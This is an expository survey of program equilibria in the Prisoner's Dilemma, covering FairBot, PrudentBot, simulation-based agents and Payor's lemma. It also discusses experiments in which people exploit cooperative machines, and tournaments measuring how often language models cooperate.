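2. If everyone else is a CooperateBot, you do best as DefectBot and get 3.
3. If everyone else is a DefectBot, you can't get more than 1, so you should be a DefectBot too and save the cost of checking.

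If everyone starts as PrudentBot, you do best by switching to FairBot, because PrudentBots cooperate with it too and it takes less computation to run. That leads back to step 1. So if everyone has to use the same one of these four programs, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

Garrabrant was surprised to find a much better equilibrium, in which players use different programs. Let *c* be the share of CooperateBots in a population and *p* the share of PrudentBots, with FairBots making up the rest. The middle column below gives the average scores, and the last column gives them for *e* = 0.1, when 10% are CooperateBots, 5% are PrudentBots and 85% are FairBots.

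| Program | Average score | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 − 2*p* | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 2 − *e* | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 2 + *c* − 2*e* | 1.9 |
| A lone DefectBot | 1 + 2*c* | 1.2 |

CooperateBot and FairBot score the same when *p* is *e*/2, and FairBot and PrudentBot score the same when *c* is *e*. When both conditions hold, everyone earns 2 − *e*, which is what FairBots would earn in a population of their own.

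PrudentBots keep this population stable. CooperateBots save points by not checking their opponents, and rely on the FairBots to keep defectors away. Garrabrant describes this as a kind of defection, because CooperateBots don't give up points to punish bad behaviour. PrudentBots punish them for it, taking 2 points from a CooperateBot at each meeting. When one opponent in twenty is a PrudentBot, a CooperateBot's average loss is 0.1 points per game, exactly what it saves by not checking.

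FairBots also avoid a loss, since they don't punish CooperateBots. But PrudentBots don't depend on another kind of program to punish FairBots, then another to punish anyone who didn't punish FairBots, and so on forever, because the points they gain by exploiting CooperateBots make up for the loss. PrudentBot loses 0.1 points more than FairBot to reasoning, and gets an extra point from the one opponent in ten that is a CooperateBot.

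This supports part of Danielson's defence of the prudent rule. Without PrudentBots, CooperateBots could spread through the FairBots until defectors could outscore FairBots by exploiting them. With *e* at 0.1, this happens once CooperateBots are more than 45% of the population. But CooperateBots survive in Garrabrant's equilibrium and do as well on average as the rest of the population, whereas Danielson's reciprocal cooperators eventually eliminated unconditional cooperators.

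If we add judges to the same model with a share *j*, a PrudentBot gets 1 from a judge and a FairBot gets 2, so PrudentBot outscores FairBot only when *c* is greater than *j* + *e*. An exploiter therefore needs enough unconditional cooperators to make up for both the cooperation it loses from judges and the extra checking cost. A judge would do badly in Garrabrant's population, though, because it defects against PrudentBots and gets only 1 from them. If it loses *e* for its own check, it averages 1.85 in the example, less than everyone else.

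### Could another program do better?

Garrabrant also argued that no other modal agent could upset this equilibrium. PrudentBot makes the best move against all three programs, so a more successful program would have to do the same with only one level of reasoning, exploiting CooperateBot while still getting FairBot to cooperate.

No program with one level can defect against CooperateBot and still reach mutual cooperation with FairBot, because it can't assume that PA is consistent, as PrudentBot does by using PA+1. PA therefore can't rule out a case in which FairBot looks exactly like CooperateBot to the program. The program would defect against FairBot in that case, so PA can't prove that it will cooperate with FairBot, and FairBot won't cooperate without that proof.

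There are also worse equilibria. Besides universal defection, Garrabrant found one in which FairBots make up a share *e* of the population and the rest are DefectBots. Players earn an average of only 1 in both. A reader found another that contains all four programs and exists when *e* is between ¼ and ⅓. At *e* = 0.3, the population is 50% FairBots, 30% CooperateBots, 10% DefectBots and 10% PrudentBots. Everyone earns 1.6, slightly less than the 1.7 in the good equilibrium.

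### Cycles

Garrabrant simulated populations in which each program's numbers grew in proportion to its score. After a small disturbance, the programs' shares slowly spiralled away from the good equilibrium, which limits its usefulness. For a small *e* and almost any starting mixture of the four programs, the population went round in a large cycle and consisted almost entirely of FairBots most of the time.

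The scores in the table explain each stage. Take *e* = 0.1 again:

1. When nearly everyone is a FairBot, FairBots earn 1.9 and a rare CooperateBot earns almost 2. CooperateBots become more common.
2. Once CooperateBots are more than 10% of the population, PrudentBots earn more than FairBots. With 20% CooperateBots and 1% PrudentBots, PrudentBots earn 2, CooperateBots 1.98 and FairBots 1.9.
3. When PrudentBots pass 5%, CooperateBots earn less than FairBots and their share starts to shrink.
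4. With few CooperateBots left to exploit, PrudentBots are paying for a check that earns them almost nothing. FairBots replace them, and the cycle starts again.

In the earlier models, unconditional cooperators could spread among tit-for-tat players by chance alone if nobody made mistakes. Here they have an advantage from the beginning because they take fewer resources to run. This cycle also lacks the long periods of defection that followed in those models. In Garrabrant's simulations DefectBots stayed very rare, and the smaller he made *e*, the fewer starting mixtures ended in universal defection.

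He also tried a version in which players never die or switch programs. At each step, a new player joins and adopts whichever program would score best against the existing population. Unless there were very few FairBots and PrudentBots at the start, newcomers alternated among CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and none chose DefectBot.

Garrabrant called his work a first draft and hoped that someone else would check it and turn it into a paper. He believed, but hadn't proved, that universal defection is the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same program, even if they can choose any modal agent. For both the outward spiral and the cycles, he relied on simulations that included only four programs, and a wider choice might change what happens when the population moves away from equilibrium.

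The results may also depend on how he penalized reasoning. FairBot loses *e* in every game, even against CooperateBot, whose code is so short that its behavior is obvious. One reader suggested basing the penalty on the length of the opponent's code or on the time it takes to find and check a proof. FairBot would then lose very little against CooperateBot and more against another FairBot. The equilibrium shares would change, but CooperateBot would still avoid some penalty by never checking, and PrudentBots would still have to make up the penalty for their second check by exploiting CooperateBots.

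## Programs that simulate instead of prove, and how they treat blind cooperators, 2016 to 2026

FairBot's definition puts no limit on its search for proofs, so no computer could run it exactly. Researchers have since designed players that a computer could run, most of which also cooperate with CooperateBot. Attempts to make these players prudent have had mixed results.

### FairBot with a limited search

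In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots with high enough limits cooperate with each other even if their limits differ. A FairBot with a limit is still fair to CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is very short.

PrudentBot is harder to limit than FairBot. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld writes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the choice of which proofs to search matters more for PrudentBot, and that open problems remain.

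### Simulating the opponent

Even a limited search is useless if you can't prove anything about your opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network. You can still run such an opponent to see what it does. In 2019 Oesterheld published a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever, the ε-grounded FairBot:

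1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with your own code as its input.
3. Make the same move as the opponent made in the simulation.

Suppose that ε is 0.1 and two copies of the program play each other. Each copy, real or simulated, has a one in ten chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates the other. Eventually a simulated copy cooperates without running a simulation of its own. The program simulating it then makes the same move, and so does each program above that, up to the real player, so two copies always cooperate.

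The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. With ε at 0.1, the chance of needing 50 or more is about 0.5%. The average scores are:

| Opponent | ε-grounded FairBot gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0.9 | 1.2 |

So this program is fair too, but it isn't quite unexploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten. A smaller ε reduces this loss but requires more simulations. Opponents do best by cooperating as long as ε is below one half. (In the notation used earlier, *a* is 1 and *b* is ε.)

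The 2023 essay *Acausal normalcy* argues that proofs take much less computation than nested simulations. Oesterheld agreed in his AXRP interview that running the same exchange repeatedly is wasteful. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every simulation.

### What prudence would cost a simulator

Daniel Filan, who was interviewing Oesterheld, thought it was sad that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld was less sure, because he thinks the right response depends on where the CooperateBot came from. In a tournament he would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots, since he imagines that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful. But if someone who knows the research submits a CooperateBot, it may be part of a plan.

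For example, your opponent might choose at random among CooperateBot and the copycats described earlier, each of which treats you as you would treat the one before it. Suppose CooperateBot has a 10% chance, the first copycat has a 9% chance, and each later copycat's chance is nine tenths of the previous one's. If you exploit only CooperateBot, you gain 1 point when you meet it and lose 2 when you meet the first copycat, so on average you gain 0.1 points and lose 0.18.

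If you want to exploit CooperateBots, you could add PrudentBot's test to the simulating program. When the program doesn't cooperate at once, it first runs the opponent against DefectBot, and defects if the opponent cooperates. With ε at 0.1, the modified program earns 2.9 on average from CooperateBot instead of 2.

But a copy of the new program also cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten, and the test then misclassifies it as a CooperateBot. This can happen at every level of simulation. If *x* is the chance that a copy cooperates, then *x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9*x*, so two copies cooperate only 53% of the time and average about 1.53 points. If the program instead runs the opponent against DefectBot three times, and defects only if the opponent cooperates every time, two copies cooperate 99% of the time. Prudence then requires a few extra simulations and lowers the score against a copy by about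 a hundredth of a point.

### A repeated game inside the program

Oesterheld's 2019 program reacts to a single simulated move. Cooper and colleagues designed one that works through an imaginary repeated game. It reads a list of random numbers, counts how many come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the players, including itself, on the same list with some numbers removed from the front, which puts them in earlier rounds. It can then respond to their moves with any strategy.

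The design also works for three or more players. The 2019 program doesn't extend easily to such games, because if every player simulates two others, the simulations can multiply faster than they finish. The new program would also take infinitely long on average when ε is small, but Cooper and colleagues proved that storing the results of simulations instead of repeating them makes the average time finite.

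They also proved that if the players share the same random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without shared random numbers, no program that only simulates can sustain all of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14. The other two can limit everyone to 9 by both hiring a lawyer, but a single lawyer has no effect. Without shared random numbers, the two can't coordinate this punishment well enough, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

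These theorems don't determine whether a program should exploit CooperateBot. However, Cooper and colleagues also proved that, with shared random numbers, a program's average score equals its score per round in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program can therefore probe its opponent as Tester did in Axelrod's tournament, but in simulated rounds.

Suppose the program defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the opponent has cooperated both times, the program defects from then on. Otherwise it cooperates once more and then plays tit for tat. With ε at 0.1, it averages 2.91 against CooperateBot and 1.92 against a program that plays tit for tat, whereas cooperating throughout would average 2 against either. The probe gains 0.91 against the first and loses 0.08 against the second, so it raises the program's overall average if there is at least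 one CooperateBot for every eleven tit-for-tat programs. It also shows how the opponent responds to this program's own defection, so the program doesn't need a third party like DefectBot.

### Do the different designs cooperate with each other?

Programs of different kinds would be no better than CliqueBots if none of them cooperated with the others. Oesterheld proved that FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, a modified PrudentBot, and a program called CIMCIC all cooperate with each other. His proofs ignore limits on the length of the search.

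FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, either at once or by copying FairBot's move. So if there is such a proof, the ε-grounded program cooperates, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") cooperates with CooperateBot, although its rule sounds prudent. In logic, "if I cooperate, you cooperate" is true whenever you cooperate, even if your move doesn't depend on mine, so CIMCIC can prove this statement about CooperateBot.

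The original PrudentBot cannot prove that the ε-grounded FairBot will defect against DefectBot, because it sometimes cooperates. Oesterheld's modified version therefore accepts an opponent if it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot passes this test only when θ is at most 0.9. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects against it and averages 1.2 instead of 2. PrudentBot can still exploit CooperateBot with a lower threshold, because CooperateBot never defects.

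### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch publicised a result by James Payor that can replace Löb's theorem in arguments like these. Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will, or □*x* → *x*. The lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

In words, if we can prove that a group cooperates whenever it can prove itself trustworthy, then we can prove that it cooperates. The argument is short:

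1. A group that cooperates is trustworthy. So if there is a proof that it cooperates, there is also a proof that it is trustworthy.
2. By assumption, the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy.
3. Together, these show that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it will. In other words, we have proved that it is trustworthy.
4. By the assumption again, it cooperates.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) estimates that proving group cooperation this way takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. The shorter proof also doesn't need a statement that refers to itself. Avoiding Löb's theorem may matter for programs that reason with probabilities, since *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the theorem fails in some theories of uncertain reasoning.

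Groups of this kind are fair. If you replace one member with a CooperateBot, the lemma's condition still holds, so the others still cooperate.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes a two-player version called Payorian FairBot. It cooperates when it can prove that, if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent will cooperate. The post proves that it cooperates with a copy of itself and with CooperateBot. A follow-up in July was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", and the two programs are equivalent if proof length is unlimited. If there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, that conditional is provable too, so Payorian FairBot cooperates. Conversely, if Payorian FairBot cooperates, checking the proof it found proves that its own cooperation is provable. Together, these two proofs give a proof that the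 opponent cooperates, which is all that FairBot requires.

### Is the test against DefectBot arbitrary?

Oesterheld called PrudentBot's test "hacky" because how an opponent treats DefectBot is only indirect evidence of how it would treat you if you defected. Barasz and colleagues had shown that the simplest modal agents cannot be prudent without a third party, but forum users have tried to avoid this requirement.

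*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a program that uses a weak and a strong system of logic. The program defects if it can prove in the weak system that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it can prove this only in the strong system. It exploits CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove, but cooperates with a copy of itself if the two systems are suitable, such as PA and PA+1.

The post claims that the program also cooperates with some FairBots, but a commenter pointed out that both programs defect if the program's weak system and FairBot's system are both PA. Using a weaker system, such as Robinson arithmetic, doesn't help. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof, and even a very weak system can confirm this by checking the proof step by step. The program would then defect, so FairBot's proof would have been wrong. Prudence therefore makes the program lose a point against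 every FairBot, unless a limit on proof length stops the weak search in time.

In the discussion of the Payorian FairBot post, its author suggested a prudent version that would cooperate only if the opponent cooperates when there is a proof that the program will cooperate, and defects when there is a proof that the program will defect. The author later found that establishing cooperation between this version and FairBot required a further assumption of consistency, and wrote that this "seems fatal".

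Another reader proposed SharkBot, which exploits opponents that would cooperate even if its defection were provable. To cooperate, SharkBot requires Payorian FairBot's condition and a second one, that there is no proof that both the opponent cooperates and SharkBot's defection is provable. CooperateBot fails the second condition, and by Löb's theorem SharkBot provably defects against it.

The reader was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but offered no proof. Taken literally, with unlimited searches in PA, the rule leads to mutual cooperation in neither case. SharkBot cooperates only if a certain statement has no proof, and you can't prove in PA, for any statement, that it has no proof. FairBot therefore can't prove that SharkBot will cooperate, and defects. SharkBot's two conditions are both met, so it cooperates and gets 0. Two SharkBots defect against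 each other. Someone replied in the discussion that conditions of this type cause trouble when searches are unlimited and that limits on proof length might help, but nobody there proved that they would.

A further comment compared what the two proposals do if they run out of time. SharkBot exploits an opponent only after proving that it can, so it cooperates if its second search fails. The prudent version of Payorian FairBot defects if it can't prove that its opponent would retaliate. With little computing power, it would therefore defect against cleverer opponents that do retaliate, leaving both worse off. The commenter advised that a program should make sure its opponent cooperates unconditionally before trying to exploit it.

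## Experiments on how people treat human and machine cooperators

Before choosing its own move, PrudentBot can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. People in a laboratory can be just as certain of their partner's move if the experimenter tells them what it was. Many still cooperate, giving up the extra payoff from defecting, but fewer do so when that payoff is larger or when they think their partner is a machine.

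As early as 1965, Shure, Meeker and Hansford studied how well pacifists do in negotiations, in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*. Many later experiments use a simpler set-up, the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing.

### When the other player has already cooperated

Once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, just as she would against an unconditional cooperator. The first player may have hoped she would cooperate in return, but the players are anonymous, so he would have made the same choice with anyone else in her place. She therefore defects if she follows the prudent rule and cooperates if she follows the fair one.

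*Reluctance to initiate cooperation* (2025) describes two experiments of this kind in Japan. Each player has 500 yen and can keep it or give it to the other player, in which case the experimenters double it. The resulting payoffs match Philipps's scores at 500 yen per point. In the first experiment, 76 students only said what they would do. 76.3% said they would give their money if their partner had given, compared with 1.3% if their partner had kept it. When both players had to choose at the same time, 42.1% said they would give.

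The second experiment used real money and 161 adults with an average age of 44. Each played only one role. Among those who moved second, 90.7% repaid a gift and 7.4% gave to a partner who had kept the money. When both players chose at the same time, 56.4% gave. The article also cites a 1996 experiment by Watabe and colleagues, in which 75% of second players repaid cooperation and 12% cooperated after a defection.

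So most of these second players followed the fair rule, but it's less clear that they would have done the same for someone they knew to be an unconditional cooperator. At the repayment rates in the paid experiment, a first player would average 1.81 points by giving and 1.15 by keeping the money, so even a selfish person should give. Second players may have thought their partner had taken a risk in the hope of a fair exchange.

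*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky 1992), an earlier and much-discussed study, found less generosity. Many people defect when they know that the other player has defected or that he has cooperated, but cooperate when they don't know what he has done. This is odd, because someone who would defect in either case seems to have no reason to wait to learn his choice before defecting. It would make sense for a person who treats her own choice as evidence about the other player's, as Lewis's opponents recommend, because her choice can be evidence only while his is unknown. Once she learns that he has cooperated, she has no more to gain from cooperating than she would with an unconditional cooperator.

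In the Japanese experiments, by contrast, learning that the partner had cooperated made people more cooperative. *Reluctance to initiate cooperation* suggests that people treat a game more like a real exchange when they play for something tangible rather than abstract points. That might explain why cooperation was higher in the paid experiment, although those participants were also older and came from all over the country. Tangible stakes can't be the whole explanation, since three quarters of the students said they would repay a gift of imaginary money.

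### How much people will give up to be fair

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran experiments in Britain and the United States and found that the first player's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else they examined. They concluded that people were reciprocating rather than simply being altruistic. But people reciprocated less when it cost them more, whereas the fair rule makes no exception for large temptations. Cooperation also declined as people repeated the game.

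Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, tested whether the same person chooses differently when the payoffs change. They asked 138 people in the United States to play eight games without learning any results until the end. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points. Defecting against a cooperator paid 600 or 800 and left the cooperator with between 20 and 180. For each game, participants stated how they would respond to cooperation and to defection.

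Only 13% of second players matched the first player's move in all eight games, and another 13% defected in all of them whatever the first player did. The other 74% changed their strategy at least once. They were more likely to return cooperation when exploiting the first player would gain them less and when it would make the first player lose more.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 that predicts this pattern. In their model, people dislike having more than others, though they dislike having less even more. Let *β* be the number of points an outcome loses in value to you for each point you are ahead of the other player. If Rose keeps both caps, she is 3 points ahead of Bill, so the outcome is worth 3 − 3*β* to her. Giving him her cap is worth 2, so she will give it if *β* is above one third. In the eight games of Gächter and colleagues, the threshold runs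 from 0.17 to 0.48. Someone with a *β* of 0.3 would cooperate with a cooperator in the four games where exploiting him yields 600, and exploit him in the other four.

A dislike of inequality, unlike a fixed concern for other people's points, doesn't lead you to cooperate with defectors as well, because giving your cap to a defector would leave you with 0 and him with 3. But it gives you a reason not to defect against Bill only if you mind being ahead of him, and few people mind being ahead of a vending machine.

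### People who always contribute

An unconditional cooperator in a group may influence people who would not otherwise have cooperated. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, studied people who contribute to a group in every round, whatever the others do. They began with data from an earlier experiment, which Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors* describes. In each round, each member of a group of four had 60 cents and could either keep it or pay it into a group account. Each payment gave all four members, including the payer, 40 cents.

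This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for four players. Contributing costs a player 20 cents and gives the other three 120 cents between them. If everyone contributes, each player gets 160 cents, and if nobody does, each keeps 60. A player who keeps his money while the other three contribute gets 180.

Weber and Murnighan concluded from four studies that a person who contributes in every round makes others contribute more and often comes out ahead, although the usual reasoning treats such a person as an easy victim. He doesn't need to change the others' behaviour very much. He gives up 20 cents a round and gets 40 cents for each extra contribution he prompts, so he breaks even if each of the other three contributes in one more round out of six.

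Someone who contributed in every round of an experiment may have done so because the rest of his group was contributing too, and he might have stopped in a less generous group. Steady contributors and generous groups would then be correlated even if the steady contributors had not influenced anyone. The reanalysis of old data can't rule this out by itself.

If the effect is real, it doesn't refute the prudent player's reasoning, because Bill's choice still doesn't depend on hers. He does well because other people's choices depend on his. Purely prudent players would go on taking his money, so a steady contributor does well only if at least some of the others repay kindness or follow an example. The Japanese results suggest that such people are common.

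The early Christians may be an example on a much larger scale. They taught people to love their enemies, gave to poor pagans as well as to their own poor, and nursed the sick of both groups during epidemics. Other religious societies of the time limited their help to initiates, who could be expected to return it. Yet Christianity took over the Roman Empire. Perhaps kindness to outsiders attracted converts, or such a demanding rule attracted unusually devoted members. The Christians also saved the effort of deciding who deserved help, much as the CooperateBots in Garrabrant's model save the effort of checking their opponents.

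Other groups with similar principles did worse. The Quakers founded Pennsylvania as a peaceful colony, but made repeated concessions to the British Crown, and in the 1750s many of them left the colony's government rather than conduct a war. The Cathars of medieval Europe were wiped out. There may have been many other gentle sects that nobody remembers, so the success of one tells us little about how such a policy usually turns out. Christianity may also have spread for reasons unrelated to its generosity to pagans.

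### Exploiting a benevolent machine

All these cooperators were people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat human and AI partners in the same games. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were told which kind of partner they had. In the main experiments, they also learned that the AI's developers wanted it to reason like a person. The AI copied the choices that human players had made, so it didn't cooperate unconditionally, but many participants expected it to cooperate, and some had already seen it do so.

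The clearest test was a trust game with 403 participants. The first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then take 100 points and leave the first with nothing, or choose 70 for each. A point was worth two cents, so choosing the equal split cost the second player 60 cents and gained the first $1.40. Of the second players who were trusted, 75% chose the equal split with a human partner and 34% with an AI.

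Karpus and colleagues had considered two explanations for results like this. People might defect to protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish, or they might expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of it. In the trust game, 79% of second players expected a human to trust them and 83% expected the AI to, a difference small enough to be chance. When they chose, they already knew their partner had trusted them, so they had nothing to protect themselves against.

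The researchers also used three games in which both players choose at the same time, and a longer game they designed themselves. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated.

| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, those who expected cooperation | 71% | 54% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
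| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, final choice | 43% | 22% |

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the Stag Hunt, if your partner cooperates, defecting puts you ahead of your partner but lowers your own score. The rates in this game were close enough that the difference could be chance, which suggests that people defected when it raised their own score, and not mainly to beat the machine.

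The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker than the evidence from the trust game. About a hundred people faced each kind of partner, and Karpus and colleagues got a p-value of 0.028 using a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.055, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The gap in the trust game is far too large for the choice of test to matter.

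In the trust game, the first player may have had a selfish reason to cooperate, so the reciprocity game tested how people respond to kindness. In this game, the first player begins by trusting the second, who can then stop or hand the final decision back. Handing it back risks losing everything and can't earn the second player more than stopping would. The first player then chooses between two stars for each player and all four for himself. Each star is worth 50 cents. Of the 49 people who received this kindness from a human, 43% shared, compared with 22% of the 51 who received it from an AI. Those who took everything from the AI also reported much less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

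### Why people repay machines less

Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not mind being better off than a machine. Someone with a *β* of zero towards the AI would exploit it whenever they gained by doing so. The paper also suggests that people repay cooperation because they see it as a sacrifice. A human partner could have chosen selfishly but didn't, while people may think that a machine just does what it was made to do. This resembles Seneca's view that we owe gratitude for the giver's intention. By that standard the participants made no mistake, since the AI had no intention to be kind.

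But exploiting a machine may harm its owner. In follow-up experiments with 422 people in the trust game and 214 in Chicken, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. These participants still exploited it in the trust game, though they can't have thought that nobody would lose by their choice. They may have cared less about an institution than about a person, and the researchers note that an AI earning money for a particular person might have fared better.

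The rates in the trust game are a practical problem for AI designers. The first player gains on average by trusting only if more than three in seven second players, or about 43%, are fair. A person who trusts strangers would average about 52 points, compared with 30 for stopping. An AI that did the same would average about 24, so if it learned from its own results, it would stop trusting people.

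Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the study's senior author, has a similar worry about robots on our roads and in our workplaces. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, she predicts that people who know a robot will always cooperate will exploit it. A driver who refuses to let a self-driving car join the traffic gains a few seconds and probably feels no guilt. If every driver does this, the self-driving cars wait in side roads and cause traffic jams.

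### Machines that retaliate

If people exploit machines only because they gain by it, they should cooperate with a machine that punishes defection. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. About half played with another person, and the rest with S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers correctly told roughly half of each group whether their partner was a person or a machine, and misled the others.

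People cooperated in 46% of rounds when they played with the program and in 41% when they played with a human. But those who believed they were playing with a program cooperated less, whatever their partner really was. This difference was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, even after the researchers controlled for how the partner had played. Over the whole game, the difference was about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the program's advantage over a human partner.

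This is harder to explain by selfishness. S++ is a conditional cooperator, so a prudent player has a reason to cooperate with it. Participants who cooperated more with the program tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.58), though part of this may reflect luck in how a game started. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the program like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

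S++ adapted to how people treated it. The program keeps a target for its own score, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when its partner defects. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a program, and a lower target makes S++ less likely to try to restore mutual cooperation. So a program that begins by offering cooperation may offer less of it after people defect.

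Some people exploit a machine even when they know it will retaliate. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told participants that they were playing with robots that use the grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. With Philipps's scores, cooperating with such a robot gives a higher expected score than defecting if the chance of another round is above one half. Some participants began by cooperating and defected later, perhaps because they guessed that the game was about to end. Others went back to cooperating after they had defected, which was a mistake, because by then the robot would never cooperate again.

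### Do people feel too much sympathy for machines?

Barasz and colleagues suspected that people who want to cooperate with CooperateBot are picturing a person. The experiments support this to some extent, since they suggest that people don't extend human fairness to everything that cooperates. In the trust game, people were less than half as likely to be fair to an AI as to a human, and most second players who knew they were playing a machine took the money.

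About a third cooperated, giving up 60 cents to benefit a program that had no use for the money. Some of them may have thought of the program as a person, and the instructions made this easier by describing an AI that was meant to reason like one. People would probably sympathize less with CooperateBot. But people can also share with something they know is a machine, out of habit or because they don't want to be someone who cheats.

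So the more common reaction to learning that a partner is a machine is to withdraw fairness, and people sometimes do this to a person they mistake for a machine. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 180 of the participants who thought they were playing with a program were playing with another person, and they too cooperated less. Karpus and colleagues warn that disguising machines as people to win more cooperation for them could have a similar effect. People who can no longer be sure that a stranger is human may start to treat human strangers as they now treat machines.

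## Artificial agents: how language models treat trusting players, and which rule to build, 2022 to 2026

People often exploit machines that cooperate with them, and machines can also exploit people now that companies are starting to use language models as agents that buy, sell and negotiate for others. Such an agent will sometimes meet a person or program that cooperates unconditionally, and its designer has to decide whether the agent should defect to gain the extra point.

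### Language models in repeated games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments modelled on Axelrod's, using his payoffs. Most began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Before each move, the researchers gave the model the payoffs, the recent moves and the chance that the game would end after that round, and told it to maximise its total score. Strategies that scored well became more numerous over five phases.

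The table gives the percentage of moves on which each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Google's model | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 63.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80.9 | |
| 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 47.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80.2 | |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 85.2 | GPT-4o mini, 87.6 | |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 76.8 | GPT-4o mini, 87.1 | |
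| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.2 | GPT-4o mini, 95.7 | |
| 10%, mostly language models | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92.5 | GPT-4o mini, 95.7 | Claude 3 Haiku, 95.8 |

These were small, cheap models that their makers have since replaced, and the researchers ran each tournament only once, so minor differences may be due to chance.

None of the ten classic strategies cooperated unconditionally, but Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model returned to cooperating after it had defected against a player who cooperated. In the tournament with mostly language models, Claude 3 Haiku did so 65% of the time, GPT-4o mini 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 16%. A low rate can reflect caution as well as greed, because a tit-for-tat player who has just cooperated may be about to retaliate.

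We can use these figures to estimate how often the models would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Against such a player, a model that cooperates with probability *p* after mutual cooperation and *q* after defecting will cooperate in *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*) of rounds in the long run. In the same tournament *p* was about 0.99 for all three models, so GPT-4o mini would cooperate in 99% of rounds, Claude 3 Haiku in 98% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 95%. Gemini's figures from the tournament with a 25% chance of ending give 87%.

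So the models would seldom exploit an unconditional cooperator, mainly because they seldom defect first. Once it had started defecting, Claude would stop after 1.5 rounds on average and Gemini after about six. This estimate assumes that the models would treat an unconditional cooperator like their average opponent. But they could see up to 20 past moves, and they discussed their opponent's behaviour in about three quarters of the explanations that the researchers analysed. If a model detected that its defections went unpunished, it might exploit the other player more.

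The tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round comes closest to a direct test of how models treat trusting players, because GPT-4o mini cooperated on nearly every move. Gemini defected on nearly every move, and GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. With only a one in four chance of another round, a prudent player would have defected against tit for tat as well, so Gemini wasn't singling out a weak opponent. GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned the high chance of ending in its explanations, then recommended cooperation to build trust.

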